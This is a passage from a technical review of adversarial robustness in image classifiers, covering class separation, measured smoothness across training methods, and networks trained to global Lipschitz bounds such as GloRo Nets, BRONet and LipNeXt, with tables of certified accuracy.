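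They also estimate that no classifier can exceed a certified accuracy of 67.49% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. The best method they list had reached 62.84% in 2023. This estimate is much weaker evidence than the annotations. They spread each class over the surrounding balls and measure the overlap, but classes that are far enough apart would not overlap. The classes in the dataset are 54/255 apart, so the ceiling must come from the use of kernel density estimation, which replaces each image with a small cloud of probability. With 5,000 training images per class in 3,072 dimensions, the overlap depends heavily on how wide those clouds are.

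### Images between the classes

A different problem is that ℓ∞ distance does not measure whether an image still shows the same thing. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered MNIST digits to make people read them as different digits. They made some of the changes with an algorithm and others by hand, and counted a success when at least 70% of human evaluators agreed on a new label:

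| Largest change to any pixel | Algorithm | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

For MNIST, r is 0.37. A classifier robust out to that distance, as the theorem guarantees, must keep the original label on images that people see as another digit. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a distance of 0.4. The proof was correct, but the network agreed with people on only 12% of the handmade images. For CIFAR-10, where r is 27/255, they cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers.

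This undermines the claim about the usual ε (0.1 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10) less than the claim that robustness out to r is desirable. It still matters somewhat at small radii, since even networks trained to resist changes below 0.1 did worse on the altered digits than an undefended network.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest that MNIST is so well separated, even though digits this close together can have different labels, because of how the dataset was prepared. Its digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so even an infinite supply of them might not include the images that lie between classes.

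Peer reviewers of the separation result raised a similar worry, that lighting varies and objects partly hide one another outside curated datasets. Yang and colleagues replied that different lighting makes a class more varied without making its images look like another class's. This is true of moderate changes, but darkness brings all images closer together. If two photographs are dimmed to a fifth of their brightness, no colour value in either can exceed 51, so they are less than 54 levels apart whatever they show. Yang and colleagues also warn that curated benchmarks may create a false sense of security.

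### Whether training can find the function

Yang and colleagues also tested whether ordinary networks can represent a classifier that is both robust and accurate. They used a robust training method to train standard architectures on both the training and test images. Accuracy under attack on the test images was 99.98% for MNIST, 99.90% for SVHN and 99.99% for CIFAR-10. These figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, but they are high enough to make it plausible that the architecture is not the obstacle. They don't show that a network can learn to be robust on images it hasn't seen. Without the test images, the same method reached about 42% on CIFAR-10.

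The distance-based classifier has the same limitation. It requires the distance from an input to all possible images in a class, but in practice only the distances to the training images are available. Using those distances makes it a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training image. That label could still be wrong even though every CIFAR-10 test image is at least 0.220 from any training image of a different class, because the training images of its own class may be farther away.

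As a control, Yang and colleagues replaced the labels with random ones and measured the separation again. In CIFAR-10, the average distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label was 0.476 with random labels and 0.479 with the real ones. An image's closest neighbours from other classes are therefore hardly any further away than its closest neighbours in general, at least in the ℓ∞ norm.

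With random labels, the smallest distance between classes shrank from 0.212 to 0.125 in CIFAR-10 and from 0.737 to 0.231 in MNIST, but both distances are still more than twice the usual ε. The theorem therefore still guarantees a smooth function that gives every training image its random label and is robust at the usual ε, although no classifier could predict the random label of a new image better than chance.

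## Measured smoothness and robustness across training methods

In practice, a smooth and accurate classifier has to come from training. In 2020, Yang and colleagues trained networks on four image datasets with standard training and five alternatives, then measured how smooth and how robust each network was. The smoother networks were usually more robust, but there were quite a few exceptions, which are more informative than the trend.

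### What each method adds to the loss

Standard training minimises a loss ℓ(f(x), y), usually the cross-entropy, which is large when the scores f(x) favour a wrong class or favour the correct class y only weakly. The other training methods modify this loss. Below, x′ is any image within ε of the training image x, and β, λ and μ are weights that the user chooses.

- Gradient regularisation adds β‖∇ₓℓ(f(x), y)‖₂², which penalises a steep loss at the image itself.
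- Local linearity regularisation penalises curvature. Suppose the loss is 0.1 at x, the gradient there predicts a rise of 0.3 for some small change, and the loss actually reaches 0.9. The linear prediction is off by 0.5. The method searches for the change with the largest such error, then adds λ times the error and μ times the size of the predicted rise.
- Adversarial training replaces the loss at x with the largest loss in the ball, max ℓ(f(x′), y).
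- Robust self-training keeps the loss at x and adds β max ℓ(f(x′), y). The original method also learns from unlabelled images, which Yang and colleagues left out.
- TRADES keeps the loss at x and adds β max ℓ(f(x), f(x′)), which compares the outputs at x′ with the outputs at x instead of with the correct label.

Adversarial training, robust self-training and TRADES all require the point in the ball with the highest loss, which is too hard to find exactly. They approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image slightly to increase the loss, then moves it back into the ball if it has left.

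Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph of a cat and 0.6 for the worst nearby image, with the rest going to "dog". The standard loss is 0.11 and the adversarial loss is 0.51. With β = 1, robust self-training adds the two to get 0.62, while TRADES adds to the standard loss the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two pairs of probabilities, which is 0.23. If the network instead gives "cat" a probability of 0.2 for the photograph and every nearby image, the adversarial loss is 1.61 but the TRADES penalty is zero, because the probabilities don't change. The penalty therefore encourages constant outputs even where they are wrong, and only the standard loss pushes them towards the correct label.

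### A ten-step search for the steepest slope

For each test image, Yang and colleagues searched the ball for the point x′ with the largest ratio

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞

and averaged the results over the test set. The numerator adds up the absolute changes in all the class scores. The search took ten steps of size ε/5, each in a direction that increases the ratio.

The largest ratio found may be below the true maximum but cannot exceed it. The attack on each image was also a ten-step search with steps of ε/5, so it could miss adversarial examples.

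Misleading gradients, as in Goodfellow's staircase, can cause both errors, making a network seem smoother and more robust than it is. Some of the correlation between smoothness and robustness could therefore come from how they were measured.

On CIFAR-10, with a 40-layer network and ε = 0.031, they found:

| Training | Measured slope | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 425.71 | 93.81% | 0.00% |
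| Local linearity | 94.68 | 91.44% | 22.05% |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.53 | 80.74% | 21.32% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.01 | 84.96% | 43.66% |
| Adversarial training | 26.23 | 83.51% | 43.51% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 22.42 | 85.55% | 46.63% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.05 | 84.46% | 48.58% |

The order by slope is almost exactly the reverse of the order by accuracy under attack, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

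### How much a stronger attack changes

A ten-step attack is fairly weak. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) attacked a standard ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with ten steps of PGD, which failed on 0.25% of them. The gradient of the loss at those photographs was, on average, about 100,000 times smaller than at the others, so the attack had almost no gradient to follow. AutoAttack, a fixed group of stronger attacks, succeeded on every photograph. According to *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), AutoAttack became the standard test after researchers broke many defences that had only hidden their gradients.

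PGD can overestimate robustness even with many steps. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD but only 42.43% under AutoAttack. This gap of about nine points is larger than the difference between adversarial training and the best TRADES network in the table.

Yang and colleagues repeated their tests with a multi-targeted attack, which takes 20 steps towards each incorrect class in turn. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 42.11% for adversarial training and 46.05% for TRADES with β = 6, so TRADES stayed ahead. Local linearity regularisation lost the most, falling from 22.05% to 14.58%, below gradient regularisation. Yang and colleagues wrote their own code for this method, so its poor results may not be representative. The large differences between the methods are probably real, but differences of two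 or three points could easily reverse under AutoAttack.

### Networks that break the pattern

Gradient regularisation and adversarial training produced almost equally smooth networks on CIFAR-10, with slopes of 28.53 and 26.23, but adversarial training was twice as accurate under attack. On Restricted ImageNet, the smoother network was less robust. Gradient regularisation had a slope of 887 and an accuracy under attack of 62.07%, while TRADES with β = 1 had a slope of 2,145 and reached 79.89%.

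Robust self-training does not fit the link between lower slope and higher accuracy well either. As its weight rose from 0.5 to 2 on CIFAR-10, the slope rose from 20.61 to 23.95, but accuracy under the multi-targeted attack also rose, from 38.17% to 40.06%. Adding its three networks to the other seven weakens the rank correlation between slope and accuracy under that attack to −0.70.

Adding random crops and flips to the training images also made an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network steeper and more robust. Its slope rose from 16.90 to 26.23, and its accuracy under attack rose from 33.09% to 43.51%.

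On MNIST, Yang and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger convolutional network, with ε = 0.1. The larger one follows the trend, and its smoothest version is its most robust. The smaller one does not:

| Training, smaller MNIST network | Measured slope | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.25 | 99.20% | 59.83% |
| Local linearity | 30.44 | 99.43% | 92.14% |
| Gradient regularisation | 26.05 | 99.29% | 91.03% |
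| TRADES, β = 1 | 9.69 | 99.26% | 96.60% |
| Adversarial training | 8.84 | 99.31% | 97.21% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 7.83 | 98.96% | 96.66% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 2.87 | 97.54% | 93.68% |

The smoothest network is less robust than three steeper ones. Its lower accuracy without an attack explains only part of this, because the attack also lowered its accuracy more, by 3.86 points compared with 2.10 for the adversarially trained network.

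Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences in slope may be noise. The SVHN results include two networks trained adversarially without dropout. Their slopes are 13.03 and 16.51, perhaps because of different training settings, but their accuracies under the multi-targeted attack are within 0.3 points of each other.

### The missing margins

Yang and colleagues reported slopes but not margins, although the certificate depends on the ratio of margin to slope. Their slope adds up the changes in all the scores, so the ℓ1 form of the certificate applies, which guarantees the label if the margin exceeds the slope times ε. On CIFAR-10, the margin must exceed 0.88 for gradient regularisation and 0.81 for adversarial training.

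The attack changed the prediction from correct to wrong on 59% of test images for the gradient-regularised network and 40% for the adversarially trained one. If every image had the average slope, all of these images had margins below the threshold. This is what we would expect if gradient regularisation left many more images with small margins.

The same reasoning fits the smaller MNIST network. With a slope of 2.87, a margin of 0.29 would be enough at ε = 0.1, but the attack still succeeded on nearly 4% of the digits. Yang and colleagues say this network underfits, and its accuracy on the training images was only 97.50%. A network that fits its training data poorly will tend to have small margins, so heavy smoothing may have shrunk the margins by more than the lower slope could make up for.

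This explanation is plausible but unproven. The classifier could be very steep around a few images, which would raise the average slope, and flat around most others. The measured change can also be large when the classification is no closer to changing. If all ten scores rise by 0.08, the measured change is 0.8, but the gap between the top score and the others stays the same. Finally, the search may have underestimated the slope more for gradient regularisation, which flattens the loss at the image where the search begins.

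In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) divided each image's margin (the winning class's lead in score) by the ℓ1 norm of the margin's gradient. This ratio equals the distance to the decision boundary if the scores are linear. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the ratio exceeded 8/255 on 54.97% of images, and 55.57% survived an attack of that size. On MNIST, where the perturbations were much larger, the ratio exceeded the attack size on 56.73% of images, but 95.41% survived.

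In the reported experiments, adversarial training made the margins smaller but improved robustness because it shrank the gradients much more. Label smoothing, which trains a network to give less confident answers, also shrank the gradients on MNIST. Smaller gradients alone would be expected to improve robustness, but the margins shrank so much that robustness fell slightly.

*Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also found smaller margins after adversarial training, and calls them necessary for robustness. Smaller margins can't be necessary in general, because rescaling the scores changes the margins. A large margin doesn't guarantee a small local Lipschitz constant either. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a classifier can have any margin at an image, and a loss arbitrarily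 close to zero, while its local Lipschitz constant there is arbitrarily large.

Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) provide the most direct evidence for the margin explanation in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*. They studied versions of adversarial training that give more weight to images near the boundary. Almost all beat ordinary adversarial training under PGD, but several did far worse under AutoAttack, and the margins of those methods were concentrated near zero. One of them, GAIRAT, reached 37.7% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 48.0% for ordinary adversarial training.

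Kanai and colleagues then counted the images whose margin was smaller than ε times the sum of the gradient norms for the correct class and the steepest class. Methods with more such images generally had lower accuracy under AutoAttack. They also designed a loss that enlarges the smallest margins. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack slightly, to 49.4%, and the improvement came from the change in margins, since the gradient norms stayed roughly the same.

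### Gaps between training and test images

The networks with the highest accuracy under attack were far more robust on the images they had trained on. For CIFAR-10, the results of Yang and colleagues give these figures:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy gap, in points | Under attack, training images | Under attack, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.19 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Local linearity | 8.56 | 26.55% | 22.05% |
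| Gradient regularisation | 14.16 | 25.26% | 21.32% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 14.80 | 88.26% | 43.66% |
| Adversarial training | 16.33 | 93.45% | 43.51% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 14.23 | 94.30% | 46.63% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 14.47 | 91.23% | 48.58% |

The network trained with gradient regularisation labelled 94.90% of its training images correctly, but only about a quarter when they were attacked, so poor generalisation was not the main cause of its weakness. Adversarial training produced a network that was largely robust on its training images, but this robustness did not carry over to new ones.

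The slope does not predict these gaps well. The network trained with local linearity regularisation was much steeper than the one trained with TRADES but had a smaller gap in ordinary accuracy. The smoothest version of the larger MNIST network did have the smallest gap in ordinary accuracy, 0.02 points, but Yang and colleagues concede that smoothness does not consistently indicate generalisation.

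A gentle slope is not enough for robustness, because a function can change slowly and still have the wrong values between the training points. On an artificial regression problem with 40 training points, adversarial training produced a gentler slope than standard training (0.54 versus 1.29) but nearly twice the squared error under perturbation (0.37 versus 0.19).

### Dropout

Yang and colleagues also added dropout to several methods to see whether it would narrow the gaps. In the CIFAR-10 results below, each cell shows the value without dropout, then with it. The accuracies are measured under the multi-targeted attack, and the gaps are the differences between training and test accuracy under attack.

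| Training | Measured slope | Accuracy under attack | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 425.71 → 384.48 | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Adversarial training | 26.23 → 31.59 | 42.11% → 41.31% | 49.94 → 44.05 |
| Robust self-training, β = 2 | 23.80 → 34.45 | 40.06% → 38.66% | 43.54 → 33.07 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 22.42 → 14.69 | 44.53% → 46.38% | 47.67 → 35.03 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.05 → 8.13 | 46.05% → 49.72% | 42.65 → 26.49 |

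Dropout narrowed the gap for every robust training method, but it made networks trained with adversarial training or robust self-training steeper. For TRADES with β = 6, the gap shrank by 16 points while accuracy on test images rose by less than 4, so most of the narrowing must have come from lower robustness on the training images.

On SVHN, dropout lowered the slope for all the robust methods and raised their accuracy under attack by 2.8 to 7.7 points. With standard training, dropout raised the slope slightly, from 149.82 to 152.38.

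These pairs are better evidence for the importance of smoothness than the comparison of different losses, because the loss and the architecture stay the same within each pair. In all eight pairs with a robust training method, across both datasets, accuracy under attack moved in the opposite direction to the slope. However, dropout changes more than the slope, so this still does not isolate the cause.

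### Whether smoothness is the cause

UCSD ML concludes from these experiments that smoothness matters as much for robustness as training with adversarial examples, but the experiments cannot separate the two. Every CIFAR-10 network with more than 40% accuracy under attack had trained on worst-case perturbations, and the networks without such training reached at most about 22%. Training on perturbations could produce both the smoothness and the robustness.

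The two measurements are also related by definition. If an attack of size ε overcomes a margin of 2, the scores must have changed by at least 2 in total, so the slope is at least 2/ε. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that both measurements involve searching for the direction in which the outputs change most.

A better test is to reduce the slope without using adversarial examples, which gradient regularisation attempts to do. Finlay and Oberman (2019) reported in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* that this method was competitive with adversarial training, but Yang and colleagues used the published code and got half the accuracy under attack.

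Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues revisited the idea on ImageNet with a Swin Transformer, a more recent kind of image classifier. They trained only on unperturbed images and penalised the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient, the norm that matches ℓ∞ perturbations. The penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 0.00% to 51.58%, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training. Most of the robustness of adversarial training can therefore be achieved without training on perturbed images.

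The result depended heavily on the activation function. They trained versions of ResNet-50 with ReLUs and with GELU and SiLU, two similar functions that have no corner, and measured accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Activation | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6.82% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 30.00% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 30.58% | 33.40% |

Here, a gradient that changes gradually made it possible to train the network for a low local Lipschitz constant. The ReLU network labelled only 16.94% of unaltered images correctly, so its training had failed. Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network also uses ReLUs, which may have made gradient regularisation less effective. But that network reached 80.74% accuracy and a low slope, so its use of ReLUs is at most part of the explanation.

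Training can reduce a penalty on the loss gradient by enlarging margins or merely rescaling the scores, as well as by making slopes gentler. With two classes, the length of the loss gradient equals the slope of the correct class's lead multiplied by the probability that the network gives the wrong class. If the lead is 2 and its slope is 10, the loss gradient is about 1.2. Multiplying the scores by five raises the lead to 10 and the slope to 50 without moving the decision boundary, but the loss gradient falls to about 0.002 because the wrong class now has almost no probability. The AutoAttack results show that rescaling does not explain all of the improvement, but they do not show how much came from larger margins and how much from gentler slopes.

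Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a network so that its gradients followed the edges in the image, without penalising their length. It reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack. This suggests that where a network is sensitive matters as well as how sensitive it is, although the training may have shortened the gradients as a side effect.

### Later tests of the correlation

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares two CIFAR-10 networks that both have 45% accuracy on unaltered images. One has a proven upper bound of 15.2 on its Lipschitz constant, and the other's bound is 7,618.8. The network with the lower bound gave the correct class a lower probability on unaltered images, but its accuracy fell much more slowly as the perturbations grew. This difference in robustness can't be due to a difference in accuracy on unaltered images, but it could be partly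 due to the optimisers, which also differed.

Comparing images within a single network removes the differences between training methods. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) ranked MNIST images by the slope of the network's scores at each one. A one-step attack of size 0.25 succeeded on all 50 of the steepest images, whose average slope was 6.60, and on 14% of the 50 flattest, whose average was 2.23. The association is strong, but the comparison leaves out the images in between and does not account for the margins, so the steepest images may also have been the ones the network was least sure about.

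*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) added a smoothness penalty to ordinary linear output layers and to prototype classifiers, which label an image by its similarity to learned examples of each class. On MNIST, the average ℓ2 change needed to alter a prototype classifier's label rose from 1.57 to 2.93 with the penalty. The choice of classifier mattered more than the penalty on CIFAR-10 and a small subset of ImageNet, where prototype classifiers trained without the penalty needed clearly larger changes than linear ones trained with it.

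## Networks built to a global Lipschitz bound

Researchers have trained networks with small global Lipschitz constants that certify more images than earlier networks with local bounds. With a global bound, certifying an image also takes little more computation than classifying it. Before these results, Hein and Andriushchenko expected global bounds to be far too coarse for deep networks, and UCSD ML called global smoothness too strict.

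### Multiplying the layers' norms

A feedforward network alternates linear layers, which multiply their input by a weight matrix W and add a constant, with activation functions such as ReLU. We can bound its global Lipschitz constant one layer at a time:

1. The added constant cancels when we compare two inputs. A linear layer therefore increases the distance between them by at most the factor ‖W‖, the largest ratio of ‖Wv‖ to ‖v‖. In ℓ2 this is the spectral norm. In ℓ∞ it is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row.
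2. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its factor is 1.
3. Two inputs at distance d are at most ‖W₁‖d apart after the first layer, at most ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖d apart after the second, and so on. The constant of the whole network is at most ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖…‖Wₙ‖.

To bound one class's lead over another, we can replace ‖Wₙ‖ with the norm of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last matrix.

The product of the layers' norms can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant, because it multiplies each layer's largest stretch even when those stretches are in different directions. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two inputs by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave positive inputs unchanged and have a true constant of 1, but the product of their norms is 100. For five such pairs in a row, the product is 10 billion.

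Ordinary training does not keep this product small. Leino and colleagues computed bounds of about 54,000 for an ordinarily trained MNIST network and 12 million for a CIFAR-10 network. With a bound of 54,000, certifying a digit at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58 would require a margin of about 85,000. Neither network had any certified test images at the usual radii.

### ReLU networks and the absolute value

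One remedy is to penalise the product during training. Huster and colleagues tried this on MNIST, using a network with one hidden layer of 500 units. The penalty enlarged the certified region at first, but heavier penalties lowered accuracy and eventually stopped enlarging the region, even on the training images. Adding layers helped only a little. Huster and colleagues traced part of the problem to the bound itself.

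Their example is the absolute value |x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer maps x to (x, −x) and has an ℓ∞ norm of 1. The second layer adds the two ReLU outputs and has a norm of 2, so the product bound is 2.

Any ReLU network that computes |x| has a product bound of at least 2 in the ℓ∞ norm. To prove this, Huster and colleagues add the sizes of all the changes in a one-variable function's slope to the sizes of its slopes at the two far ends. This total is 2 for the input x, whose slope is 1 everywhere. A linear layer multiplies the largest total among its inputs by at most the layer's ℓ∞ norm, and ReLU never increases a total, so a network with a product bound of k has a total of at most 2k. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, so the total is 4 and k must be at least 2.

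The product bound is looser for functions with more corners. A zigzag whose slope switches between 1 and −1 ten times has a total of 22, so its product bound is at least 11, although its true Lipschitz constant is still 1.

Huster and colleagues extend the limit to ℓ2 by stating that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its ℓ∞ norm. This is false for the first layer above, whose spectral norm is √2. The network for |x| still has an ℓ2 bound of 2, because both its layers have a spectral norm of √2.

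### Sorting activations and residual layers

Huster and colleagues called for "universal Lipschitz networks", which could represent any Lipschitz function with a tight bound. In 2019, Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed a candidate that uses GroupSort, an activation function that splits a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. GroupSort with groups of two is called MinMax. Sorting two lists never moves them further apart, so GroupSort's Lipschitz constant is 1.

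A MinMax network can compute |x| with a Lipschitz bound of 1. The first layer produces (x, −x), MinMax puts the larger value first, and the last layer keeps only that value, with weights of 1 and 0. Both layers have an ℓ∞ norm of 1. Brau and colleagues report that Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks with constrained norms can approximate any Lipschitz function, but that the proof is for ℓ∞ and does not immediately extend to ℓ2.

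Residual layers, which add their input back to what they compute, avoid the limit while keeping ReLU. For example, a residual layer with one input can compute x − 2 ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. This layer is 1-Lipschitz because the two terms partly cancel, although bounding them separately would give 1 + 2 = 3. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. They know of no such result for functions with several outputs, such as the scores of a ten-class classifier.

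### GloRo Nets and the "cannot certify" class

Leino and colleagues built the global bound into the training loss. Their GloRo Nets, named after "globally robust", have one output more than the number of classes, and this output means "cannot certify". Let j be the winning class, and let K_ij be an upper bound on how fast its lead over class i can change. The extra output has the score

max over i ≠ j of f_i(x) + εK_ij.

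The winning score exceeds the extra score exactly when its lead over every other class i is larger than εK_ij, which is the pairwise certificate from earlier. Suppose the scores are 3.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and every K_ij is 4. At ε = 0.3 the extra score is 2.2, so the network outputs its usual label as certified. At ε = 0.6 the extra score is 3.4, so the network outputs "cannot certify".

Training treats "cannot certify" as an extra class that is never correct. The cross-entropy loss then falls if the correct class gains a larger lead or if the slope bounds shrink. Rescaling the scores does not help. In the example at ε = 0.6, multiplying the scores by ten raises the loss from about 1.0 to 4.0 if the first class is correct.

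Leino and colleagues got their best results with a GloRo version modelled on TRADES that penalizes the difference between the outputs with and without the extra class. TRADES can underestimate the damage by missing the worst perturbation, but the GloRo version uses an upper bound, which can overestimate it.

### Why a global bound can replace local ones

Theorem 3 of Leino and colleagues is the proof, mentioned earlier, that global bounds can in principle certify the same inputs as local ones. It starts with a score f for two classes and a finite set S of inputs, all of which f certifies at radius ε with its local Lipschitz constants. It states that another score g gives every input in S the same label and certifies all of them at ε with a single global constant. They build g as follows:

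1. By the halfway-point argument used for separated classes, any two inputs that f certifies with different labels are more than 2ε apart.
2. Give every point in space the label of its nearest input in S. The resulting boundary consists of flat faces, each halfway between two inputs with different labels.
3. Let g(x) be the signed distance from x to this boundary, divided by ε. Its global constant is at most 1/ε.
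4. A point on the boundary is equally far from two differently labelled inputs, so it is more than ε from each of them, and no other input in S is closer. Every input in S is therefore more than ε from the boundary and has a score larger than 1 in size, which is enough to certify it.

(At the last step, the printed proof quotes the gap between inputs as ε instead of 2ε, but the paper's own lemma supplies the 2ε.)

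The theorem guarantees matching labels only on S, whereas Leino's later result preserves the whole decision boundary. Away from S, g is a nearest-neighbour classifier. Leino and colleagues warn that training may not find such a function.

### How GloRo Nets performed

The table compares GloRo Nets with standard training and with BCP, a 2020 method that trains and certifies with local bounds. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. All radii are measured in the ℓ2 norm.

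| Data and radius | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | Standard | 99.0% | 45.4% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | BCP | 92.4% | 65.8% | 47.9% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | GloRo | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Standard | 85.7% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BCP | 65.7% | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | GloRo | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
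| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | Standard | 35.9% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | BCP | 28.8% | 26.6% | 20.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | GloRo | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% |

In all three cases, the GloRo Net's certified accuracy is higher than the standard network's accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so the GloRo Net must be more robust on these test images, even if the attack was weak. The training used no adversarial examples. These results are stronger evidence that smoothness can produce robustness than the earlier correlations between slopes and attack results, although the loss also rewards large margins.

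The comparison with BCP is less clear because GloRo Nets used MinMax activations, while BCP's analysis is specific to ReLU. With ReLUs, the best GloRo Nets certified 51.9% on MNIST, 51.0% on CIFAR-10 and 15.6% on Tiny-ImageNet. Leino and colleagues say their ReLU networks match or outperform BCP, but they do clearly worse on Tiny-ImageNet. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the activation function. An appendix also lists an earlier orthogonal network that certified 56.7% on MNIST, which reduces the improvement on MNIST from the 15 points in the main text to about 6.

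Leino and colleagues then searched for steep slopes near 100 random test images and compared the average with the global bound:

| Network | Global upper bound | Average local slope found | Local as a share of global |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 54,000 | 17.1 | 0.03% |
| MNIST, GloRo | 2.3 | 0.8 | 35% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 12 million | 96.2 | 0.0008% |
| CIFAR-10, GloRo | 15.8 | 3.7 | 23% |
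| Tiny-ImageNet, standard | 22 million | 40.7 | 0.0002% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, GloRo | 12.5 | 0.8 | 6% |

Training against a global bound also reduced the local slopes, by factors of about 20 to 50. In the construction for Theorem 3, the local and global constants are equal. In the trained networks, the local constants found were smaller than the global ones, so a tight local bound might still enlarge the certificates. However, the searches may have missed steeper slopes, and the global bound itself is somewhat loose. The steepest slope found anywhere was 83% of the bound on MNIST and about 47% on Tiny-ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, Leino and colleagues estimate that replacing the bound with the steepest slope found would raise certified accuracy from 58% to 64%, although the higher figure would no longer be proven.

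### Layers that preserve length

GloRo Nets learn to keep the product of the norms small. Other networks fix every norm at 1, usually with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input and so preserve its length. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so there is no mismatch between layers that stretch different directions, and only the activation functions can make the bound loose.

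Ordinary training steps would make the weight matrices stop being orthogonal. One solution is to train an unrestricted matrix θ and use the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is always orthogonal, as the weight matrix. In two dimensions, θ − θᵀ contains a single free number t, and its exponential is a rotation by the angle t, so t can take any value during training and the weight matrix will still be orthogonal.

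Convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, are harder to make orthogonal. BRONet, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), uses a Fourier transform to turn each convolution into separate matrix multiplications. Each matrix has the form I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which reverses every vector in the span of V's columns and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged.

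Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use no learned convolutions in *LipNeXt*. They prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapped around at its edges, preserves all distances only if it has one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore rotates the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one position and rotates them back. Each training update moves the matrix along the set of orthogonal matrices and adds at most five matrix multiplications. They trained networks of up to about two billion parameters this way.

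### Current certified accuracy

Hu and colleagues report these results for CIFAR-10, with and without extra training images from a generative model:

| Network | Generated images | Accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 68 million parameters | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
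| BRONet, 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Certified accuracy at 36/255 has risen from 58.4% with GloRo Nets in 2021 to 81.7%. At the largest radius, generated images improved BRONet by 12 points, while replacing BRONet with a much larger LipNeXt added about one point. The type of orthogonal layer seems to matter less than the data. With generated images, seven old and new methods of controlling the layers all scored between 52.2% and 54.5% at 108/255.

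LipNeXt's 92.7% accuracy is close to the 93.81% of Yang and colleagues' standard network, so on CIFAR-10 a global bound no longer requires a large loss of ordinary accuracy. But the radii are small. An ℓ2 change of 36/255 can alter one colour value by 36 levels, or all 3,072 values by about two thirds of a level each. Huster and colleagues found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class in ℓ2. Their existence proof therefore allows a radius of half that distance, 2.29, for those images, which is about 16 times larger than 36/255. For MNIST the corresponding radius is 2.03, so the test at 1.58 was much closer to the limit.

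On ImageNet at a radius of 36/255, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt has an accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2%. BRONet, with only 86 million parameters, reaches 37.6% certified accuracy without generated images and 40.7% with them. LipNeXt did not use generated images on ImageNet, so it might improve with them. At a radius of 1, a separately trained LipNeXt has an accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for the best earlier network that Hu and colleagues list.

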